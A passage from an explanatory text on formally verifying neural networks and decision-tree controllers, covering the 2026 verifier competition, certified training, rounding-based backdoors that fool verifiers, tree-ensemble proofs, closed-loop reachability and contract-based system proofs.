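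### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. These are the results of the top four tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Penalised answers |
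|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proving properties.

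The tool that came second, Vibecheck, is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Results varied widely between benchmarks, which the overall percentages do not show. In safeNLP, the benchmark on sentence embeddings, 662 of the 1,080 instances had counterexamples, which is more than half of all the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. For traffic-sign recognition networks whose weights and activations are reduced to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, but no tool proved any property.

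### Training networks to be provable

Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but does not encourage tight bounds on the network's outputs. In certified training, the program lets every pixel value in each image vary by up to ε and computes bounds on the network's scores. It then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others. Adjusting the weights to reduce this worst-case loss trains the network to give the same answer throughout that range of pixel values, and makes tight bounds easier to compute.

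Interval bounds can be so loose that a network trained on them alone loses much of its accuracy. MTL-IBP therefore combines the worst-case loss with the loss on adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 2/255 corresponds to two brightness levels. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

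| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

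The first network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, but the verifier proved local robustness for only 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%. The remaining 10.92% of images, which were also classified correctly, presumably have counterexamples within the permitted change.

These figures are not enough to tell whether the wide network or the normal one is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, at 60.28%, but if every image that timed out were in fact robust, its share would rise to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the normal network. Provable protection against larger changes also comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images, 43% of which the normal network misclassifies at 8/255.

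Certified accuracy is measured on test images. It estimates how often a verifier would succeed on new images from the same source, but engineers have no proof for a new image until they run the verifier on it. If the verifier is allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image, they could not run it on every image from a car's camera that takes 20 a second.

### How large the networks are

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. In some of these only one pixel varied, and in others all 150,528 pixel values did.

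Language models in use are far larger. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Both are transformers, which calculate how much weight each part of the input should have for the others. This involves multiplying variables together, and straight lines approximate such products less well than they approximate a ReLU.

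The competition's image transformers have at most 76,000 parameters because the proposers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify. For changes of 1/255 to each pixel value, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. A verifier can easily handle millions of stable units but may fail on a few hundred unstable ones. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. A proof about VGG16 that covers only tiny input changes therefore does not show that verifiers can handle VGG16 in general, let alone larger networks under realistic changes in weather or viewpoint.

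### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in the 64-bit format it gives 1. The order of the operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images they process together.

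Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to deceive verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few units that compute sums like those above. These units changed the network's answers if the result showed that it was running in a particular numerical format. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

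The output of other versions depended on the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, one of these networks was right on 98.11% of images when it processed ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, including earlier members of the CROWN family, in ten configurations. No configuration detected the backdoor that depended on the numerical format or the hardest of those that depended on the order of addition. The verifiers had correctly bounded the exact network, but the altered network behaved differently when it ran on a computer. Szász and colleagues did not see the hardest backdoor activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but they argue that verifiers should still detect it because engineers can rarely list every order of addition that might occur in use.

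These networks are sabotaged, and rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny. In the region around 28 m and 20 m/s, the four-unit braking network has a lowest score of 0.06, and rounding in the 32-bit format changes the score by less than 0.0001, so rounding cannot change the decision. Engineers can use the same argument elsewhere if they prove both a margin and a limit on the rounding error for the actual weights, rather than assuming the error is small.

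Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could cover the deployed network directly if the computer always performs the operations in the same known order. The verifier would calculate bounds in that order and account for every rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, so engineers can bound the rounding error.

Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the 2025 competition, they had made this claim without that restriction.

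### Catching faulty verifiers

A verifier is a program and may contain mistakes. In the competition, organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they cannot check a proof this way. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second tool must produce a valid counterexample. A false proof earns full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

On the image transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed to have proved all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It finished tenth overall and had ten penalised answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. The scores don't show whether ACT has an excellent method for these networks or whether some of its proofs are wrong.

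Benchmarks with known answers help close this gap. For SAT ReLU, its author generated 100 logical puzzles, half of them solvable, and used the translation from the NP-completeness proof to turn each into a network, so the right answer is known in advance. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, received one.

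SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track. Vibecheck and PyRAT received none, but Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and PyRAT only seven. Tools are also penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty represents a false proof. Agate, which finished last, had 955 penalties overall, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late programming error.

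Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. In the brake example, a counterexample must have y < 0. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0 would count because it gives y = 0, which is below 0.0001, although the property is true. One tool could then have proved the property while another received points for refuting it.

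The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also meets its conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrides any claimed proof. If the output meets them only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference software also rounds, and another version might give a different result in very close cases.

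A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the brake command, the certificate would list the split at x = 1 and a short argument for each half. On the left, y = x, which is at least 0, and on the right, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that the arithmetic in each is right. Engineers would then have to trust the checker but not the verifier, which is especially important when an AI tool wrote most of the verifier's code.

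Katz and colleagues named such certificates as future work in 2017. Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on them and describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition. One obstacle is length, because a certificate has to cover every case the verifier examined, whereas a counterexample is a single input. For property 1 of ACAS Xu, a certificate would have to cover tens of thousands of cases per network. The checker must also use the same arithmetic as the deployed network. A checker that uses exact real arithmetic can accept an error-free certificate for one of the backdoored digit networks.

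## How properties of decision trees and tree ensembles are proved

A decision tree has one fixed output per leaf, so a verifier only has to work out which inputs reach which leaf, without approximating the tree with linear functions. This is quick for a single tree, but proving a property of an ensemble's summed output can be as hard as proving a property of a neural network.

### Checking one tree leaf by leaf

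Each comparison on the way to a leaf limits one input, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. The small braking tree described earlier has four:

- v ≤ 15 and d ≤ 20: brake
- v ≤ 15 and d > 20: drive on
- v > 15 and d ≤ 30: brake
- v > 15 and d > 30: drive on

Suppose engineers want to prove that, at speeds up to 20 m/s, the tree brakes whenever the hand-written rule does. Only the two "drive on" leaves could violate this. In the first leaf's box, the rule's braking threshold, v²/16 + 5, is at most 19.1 m, and every distance is above 20 m. In the second leaf's box, the threshold is at most 30 m, and every distance is above 30 m. The rule never brakes in either box, so the property holds. If the engineers raise the speed limit to 25 m/s, the property fails in the second box because, at 25 m/s and 40 m, the rule brakes and the tree does not.

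The boxes also give local robustness exactly. At 18 m/s and 28 m, the tree's output is "brake". It changes to "drive on" only if the distance rises by more than 2 m or the speed falls by 3 m/s, so it stays "brake" as long as neither number changes by more than 2. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that the time for this calculation grows only in proportion to the number of nodes (branching points and leaves).

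Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compared a tree and a neural network that both play the video game Pong. The tree has 769 nodes, and they needed under 3 seconds per game state to find the largest change to the state that leaves the tree's action the same. For the network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and had returned no answer for the fifth after an hour.

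### Why a sum of trees is harder

Suppose a controller adds the outputs of two trees, and the sum must always be positive. Tree 1 gives 0.2 when the distance is below 20 m and 0.6 otherwise. Tree 2 gives 0.4 below 30 m and −0.4 otherwise. The quickest check adds the lowest output of each tree, which gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and proves nothing. But no obstacle is both nearer than 20 m and at least 30 m away, so those two leaves cannot occur together. Three pairs remain:

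| Distance | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 20 m | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 m to below 30 m | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 m or more | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The true minimum is 0.2, so the property holds.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) prove in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that bounding each tree separately is sound but not complete. With these bounds, they proved in a fraction of a second that their random forests, which average trees trained separately on random parts of the data, always output probabilities between 0 and 1. The bounds were too loose for gradient-boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

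An exact answer requires looking at combinations of leaves, one from each tree. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰, but with few inputs most of them are impossible. These trees contain at most 1,500 thresholds. If the only inputs are distance and speed, and half the thresholds apply to each, they divide the plane into at most 751², or about 564,000, rectangles. The ensemble's output is constant in each rectangle, so a computer can check them all. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, far more combinations are possible because thresholds on different pixels do not exclude each other. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, for K trees with n leaves each and m inputs, the time for an exact answer grows at most like the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵐ.

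In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble's sum can be positive. Like the proof for ReLU networks, theirs starts from a 3-SAT puzzle. Each of the n clauses becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables. The tree gives −n at the one leaf where the clause is false and 1 at the others. If every clause is true, the sum is n. If any clause is false, the sum is at most (n − 1) − n = −1. Each tree needs only four leaves, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining the trees.

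### Searching the combinations

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the ensemble into an integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and give it to a general-purpose solver. In the example, let p be 1 if the distance is below 20 m, and q be 1 if it is below 30 m. The sum of the two trees is then

0.2 − 0.4p + 0.8q

Any distance below 20 m is also below 30 m, so p ≤ q. Without this condition, the solver would return a false minimum of −0.2, at p = 1 and q = 0, instead of the true minimum of 0.2. Larger trees also need a variable for each leaf.

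Chen and colleagues use a graph instead. Each leaf is a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region, which is not true of shapes such as discs. Every clique with one leaf from each tree is therefore a combination that some input reaches, so the verifier can find these combinations by comparing boxes only in pairs.

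Listing all the cliques of a large ensemble would take too long, so the method merges a few trees at a time into one larger tree that contains only the possible combinations. It then adds up the worst output of each group to get a bound. Merging more trees tightens the bound, which is valid at every stage, so engineers can stop at any point.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) describe a third method in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*. It starts with the loose bounds and splits the inputs only where it has to, much like branch and bound. In the example, it first computes a lower bound of −0.2, which is too loose to settle whether the property holds. It then splits the distances by the leaves of tree 1. Below 20 m, the sum is 0.6. From 20 m upwards, tree 1 gives 0.6 and tree 2 gives at least −0.4, so the sum is at least 0.2. This completes the proof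 without splitting the distances by the leaves of tree 2. The memory needed grows only linearly with the number of trees. The 2019 version of their tool, VoTE, uses the same number format and order of addition as the software that trains the ensembles, which avoids much of the rounding problem that affects proofs about neural networks.

### The ensembles these methods handled

All the results below concern local robustness. Its exact value is the smallest change to the input that alters the decision, and the clique method gives a lower bound on that value.

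| Method | Source | Task | Trees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | Kantchelian and colleagues | telling a written 2 from a 6, 784 inputs | 1,000 of depth 4 | exact value for 100 images |
| Clique method | Chen and colleagues | the same | 1,000 of depth 4 | 81% of the exact value in 0.6 s per image; integer programming took 23 s |
| Clique method | Chen and colleagues | particle physics, 28 inputs | 300 of depth 8 | 79% of the exact value in 1.3 s per example; integer programming took 68 minutes |
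| Listing all combinations | Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani | vehicle collisions, 6 inputs | 25 of depth up to 20 | 42 minutes for 3,000 examples |
| Splitting where needed | Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani | all ten digits, 784 inputs | 150 of depth 10 | 1.9 hours for the test set, with 68 images unsolved |

The verifier can handle ensembles of 1,000 trees here because it can immediately discard most leaves, which lie outside the small region around one image. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to list every combination of leaves for digit ensembles over all possible images, they succeeded with four trees but stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours.

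Training can make ensembles more robust, but often makes them harder to verify. Chen and colleagues tested a training method that considers the worst small change to each example. For a 200-tree digit classifier, the average change needed to alter a decision rose from 0.011 to 0.264 of a pixel's range, and accuracy stayed at 98%. On the particle physics data, accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. Integer programming took 615 seconds per image on the robust digit classifier, up from 367.

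Kantchelian and colleagues trained another 1,000-tree ensemble on images with up to 28 altered pixels. It resisted changes to a few pixels much better but became more sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels. The solver was still searching after a day. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added random noise to the training data for their largest vehicle forest. The share of robust examples rose from 29.6% to 32.7%, while verification time rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours.

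*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the models fastest to verify were also less robust. The paper also says that nobody had yet designed a training method to produce models that can be verified quickly.

Verifiers can also check properties other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) replaced the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with boosted ensembles of 200 trees. They sampled two million inputs for each network, recorded its advice, and replaced every sample that violated one of the ten properties examined by Katz and colleagues. The ensembles gave the same advice as the networks on more than 95% of held-out samples, and most proofs took about a second. Some ensembles violated properties 2, 6, 7 and 9, although no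 training example did. Reluplex had proved two of these, properties 6 and 9, for the original networks.

### Turning a neural controller into a tree

Engineers can train a neural network to control a system and then extract a tree that imitates it. Bastani and colleagues do this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. The neural controller runs the system, and a program records each situation with the chosen action.
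2. The program trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree runs the system. Its mistakes lead to new situations, and the program adds these to the data with the action the neural controller would have taken.
4. The program trains a new tree on all the data, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action is costly, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

If a braking car gets a wrong command 200 m from an obstacle, the next command can correct it, but at 30 m the error may cause a collision. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong command does more harm, so its tree uses more of its branches on them. Its 769-node tree plays Pong perfectly, as does the neural network it imitates, while DAGGER, an earlier method without the weighting, needed 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still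 larger than their performance requires.

Some tasks are harder to imitate. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

### Safety proofs for tree controllers

In a simplified version of Pong, a ball bounces off the walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree that played 50 games of 250 steps without a miss. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. They fixed this by adding a comparison at the top of the tree to correct one poor action. Making the paddle slightly longer instead also worked. After either change, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. The proof covers games of any length because a ball that starts in the upper half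 of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, and the same argument then applies to the next steps.

They had no such argument for cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Their proof covers only the first ten steps and approximates the real motion with linear equations.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended such proofs to more steps. Its verifier starts with a box of all permitted starting states, cuts it along the boundaries of the leaves, and applies each leaf's action to its piece. It encloses each result in a new box and repeats this for up to 200 steps. König and colleagues tested six tree controllers, three of them from VIPER, that had scored at least 490 out of 500. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but none for 200. A failed proof may be a false alarm because the boxes are slightly too large, but they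 found real failures in two of the trees. One tree failed from 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the problem.

König and colleagues also use failed proofs to retrain the tree. They trace each failure back several steps and start half of the new training runs from there. On cart-pole, the average number of proved steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and none reached a proof for 200 steps. The results were better for a car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. In 53 of 60 runs, retraining produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. Retraining without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs.

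These proofs check the system only at each step, so they could miss a pole that briefly passes its limit between steps. König and colleagues report that Schilling and colleagues (2023) instead compute the states that tree-controlled systems can reach in continuous time. But they also report that earlier proofs for the car, including those by Schilling and colleagues, cover only 15–30% of the starting positions.

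### Readability and verifiability

A tree can be easy to verify and still too large for a person to read. VIPER's Pong tree, for example, has 769 nodes, 385 of which are leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a deep tree's action, but people cannot work through the calculation.

A decision tree can still be a complex model. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts neural controllers into trees that compute the same function. For example, the brake command ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) becomes a tree with three leaves, which return 0 when x is at most 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. In the worst case, a network with 300 units could need a tree with 2³⁰⁰ leaves.

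Small trees are readable enough that people can edit them. Bastani and colleagues could repair their 31-node Pong tree by hand, but they used a solver to find its error, even though a person could read all 16 leaves. For cart-pole, a tree with a single comparison achieved a perfect score. That tree is easy to understand, but it does not describe how the cart and pole move over many steps, and whether the pole stays up depends on that motion.

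A readable tree also needs meaningful inputs. The Pong tree receives seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, which Bastani and colleagues extracted from the images beforehand. A tree can compare pixel values instead, but a person can't learn anything about an obstacle from a rule that one pixel is darker than 0.3. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that a digit-recognition ensemble changed its answer after an invisible change to a single pixel. In the braking car, a readable tree would still get its distance from the camera network.

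## From a proved component to a safe system

A controller's output affects the world, and therefore the controller's next input. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Most of the proofs described so far cover a single run of a component, but a car's controller runs ten or more times a second for as long as the car drives.

Suppose engineers prove that a network's acceleration command never differs by more than 0.1 m/s² from that of a controller known to be safe. If the command is always 0.1 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it, the car is 1 m/s too fast after 10 seconds and has travelled 5 m too far. After a minute, those errors are 6 m/s and 180 m. In practice, the network may brake harder as the gap to the car ahead shrinks, which would keep the speed and distance errors small. The proved property does not show which happens, because it does not describe how the car moves.

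### Computing the reachable states

Closed-loop reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can get to from given starting states. In the usual model, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, define a calculation of this kind, which in outline goes as follows:

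1. The tool starts with all permitted starting states, for example a range for each position and speed.
2. It bounds the controller's output over this set.
3. It bounds the motion over one control period, for every state in the set and every output within the bounds. This gives the states at the end of the period and all states on the way there.
4. It checks whether any of these states is unsafe. If none is, it takes the states at the end of the period as its new starting set and returns to step 2.

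The computed sets must include every state the modelled system can reach, so if they contain no unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered. They may also include states the system never reaches, so an unsafe state in them may be a false alarm.

The proof normally covers only the periods the tool has computed. But if the set of states computed for one period lies entirely inside the previous period's set, later periods cannot add any states, so the proof holds for all time.

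### Why the sets grow

Suppose a cruise controller corrects half of its speed error in each period. An error between −1 and 1 m/s shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s. A tool that stores only ranges records −1 to 1 m/s for the error and −0.5 to 0.5 m/s for the correction. It doesn't record that a positive error always comes with a negative correction, so it adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 m/s. After ten periods, the true error is at most 0.001 m/s, but the tool's bound is 58 m/s.

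Better tools avoid most of this by using linear bounds, like those used for single networks, or polynomial ones, but these are still approximations. Each period adds a little excess to the set, and the next period starts from the enlarged set. The approximations are also looser over a larger set, so the excess can grow at an increasing rate. Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces can grow quickly, as it can with a single network.

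### Five seconds of cruise control

The ARCH competition compares tools for this kind of analysis every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a benchmark in which a car with a neural controller follows a lead car that suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². The network has five layers of 20 units. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command. The starting ranges are:

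- lead car: position 90 to 110 m, speed 32 to 32.2 m/s
- following car: position 10 to 11 m, speed 30 to 30.2 m/s
- acceleration of both cars: zero

For five seconds, the gap between the cars must be at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds times the following car's speed. At the start, the gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79 m, and the required gap is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m. The lead car is initially 1.8 to 2.2 m/s faster, so the gap grows by about 0.2 m in the first control period, from 79–100 m to about 79.2–100.2 m. The tool then bounds the network's output over the new ranges and continues for another 49 periods, during which the lead car becomes slower than the following car.

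All four tools in the competition proved the rule in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, analysed a slightly different system in which the controller updates its command continuously.

The five-second proof does not show that the network reacts to the lead car at all, because a car that ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s would also satisfy the rule for five seconds. It would travel 151 m while the lead car traveled about 139 m, so the gap would shrink only from 79 m to 67 m. It would break the rule after almost 7 seconds and hit the lead car after about 10.

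### Twelve small systems

The competition had 12 benchmarks, including pendulums, a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft and aircraft collision avoidance. Several of them have more than one instance, with different controllers or starting conditions, and the tools did not all attempt the same ones:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time for cruise control | Slowest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
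| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 3.2 s | 7 minutes |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 2.9 s | 58 minutes |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 s | 14 minutes |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 s | 33 s |

(For immrax, Sasaki and colleagues' table lists one of the two refutations, on controlling the attitude of a rigid body, but their text describes it as a proof.)

On seven benchmarks, at least one tool proved every instance. On the double pendulum and collision avoidance, the tools proved some instances and refuted others, and on the airplane benchmark they found a violation. CORA solved cart-pole only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its size. No tool solved spacecraft docking, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed sets grew too large to prove anything.

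Splitting the starting states can make verification slow. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided them into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA represented sets differently and took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

The controllers have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and the properties the tools proved cover 1 to 20 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues point out that other tools can analyse larger networks in isolation. The benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the returning tools solved essentially the same instances, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

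Training a controller on whole sets of states can make it faster to verify. In one benchmark with two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

Small changes to the system model can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the safe range in time. The tool immrax found a starting point from which the same controller fails when it updates continuously.

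In the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has some choice in how hard to accelerate. Suppose the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 ft/s. It provably stays more than 100 ft above or below the intruder for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer. Neither calculation covers a pilot who switches between the two accelerations.

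### Searching backwards from collisions

ACAS Xu has to work over a far larger range of starting conditions than these benchmarks. The proofs by Katz and colleagues cover only the advice its networks give, but an advised turn may come too late, or later advice may undo it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. Their assumptions favour the system:

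- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The other aircraft, which carries the system, also keeps a constant speed and receives new advice every second.
- Its pilot or autopilot follows all advice exactly and at once, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for weak turns and 3 for strong ones.
- The sensors make no errors.

They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. The search then works backwards:

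1. It divides all such collision states into about 1.27 million small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the previous advice, and whether their vertical separation is changing.
2. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier if they followed the given advice.
3. It rounds these earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on the grid points, and keeps only the states in which the networks would really have given that advice.
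4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Because the inputs are rounded, the search only has to run the networks, not bound their outputs, so it works for networks of any size. But aircraft that collide when the inputs are rounded may not collide without rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each encounter they found on the original networks and, if the aircraft did not collide, made the grid finer.

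Bak and Tran usually found collisions with the original networks within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft is already flying away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

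They also obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but only for the system with rounding. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 ft/s, just below this range, they again found a collision when using the original networks.

Random simulation would probably have missed that collision. When the aircraft were changing their vertical separation, as in this encounter, there were on average 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, or about one in 21 million. In 150 million simulations of this kind, no collision involved an equipped aircraft flying faster than 343 ft/s. For aircraft at the same altitude, about one simulation in 88,000 ended in a collision. The simulations drew their starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range, so these are not accident rates for real traffic.

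Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could be attractive for certification. If engineers also build the rounding into the deployed system, the proof applies to that system. The system would probably perform slightly worse, and its networks would behave much like the lookup table they were meant to replace.

### Splitting the proof with a contract

The proofs so far either stop after some seconds or require a search through the whole system. Engineers can instead divide the work with a contract, which states what a component assumes of its inputs and what it then guarantees of its outputs. For a network N and a contract C, they prove two statements:

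- N meets C.
- For every controller f that meets C, the system with f is safe.

Suppose that a network N meets a specification, and that the system is safe with any component that meets it. Then the system with N is safe. A network verifier can prove the first statement without a model of the car or aircraft. The second statement does not depend on N, so it stays valid when developers retrain the network, and they only have to repeat the first proof.

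Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, illustrate this with a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor misstates the car's position by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change c in velocity. Its contract is

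if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s − r| < 1.25

The expression 2s − r equals s + (s − r), which is roughly where the car would be next if it repeated its last movement. The contract therefore requires a command that cancels most of this predicted offset and brings the car back towards the centre.

The second statement now needs only algebra. Let p and q be the true current and previous positions, and let Δw be the change in wind speed. Without a command, the car would repeat its last movement, p − q, apart from the change in the wind. Its next position is therefore

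p + (p − q) + c + Δw = (c + 2s − r) − 2(s − p) + (r − q) + Δw

The contract guarantees that the first term on the right is smaller than 1.25 in size. The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind at most 1, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 units from the centre. The next reading is within 3.25, so the contract applies again and the same argument holds for the following step. Therefore, if the first two positions are within 3 units of the centre, the car stays within 3 units for any number of steps.

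The simple formula c = r − 2s meets this contract exactly. The contract also allows any command within 1.25 of that value, so a network can serve other goals too, such as a smoother ride.

### Contracts from differential dynamic logic

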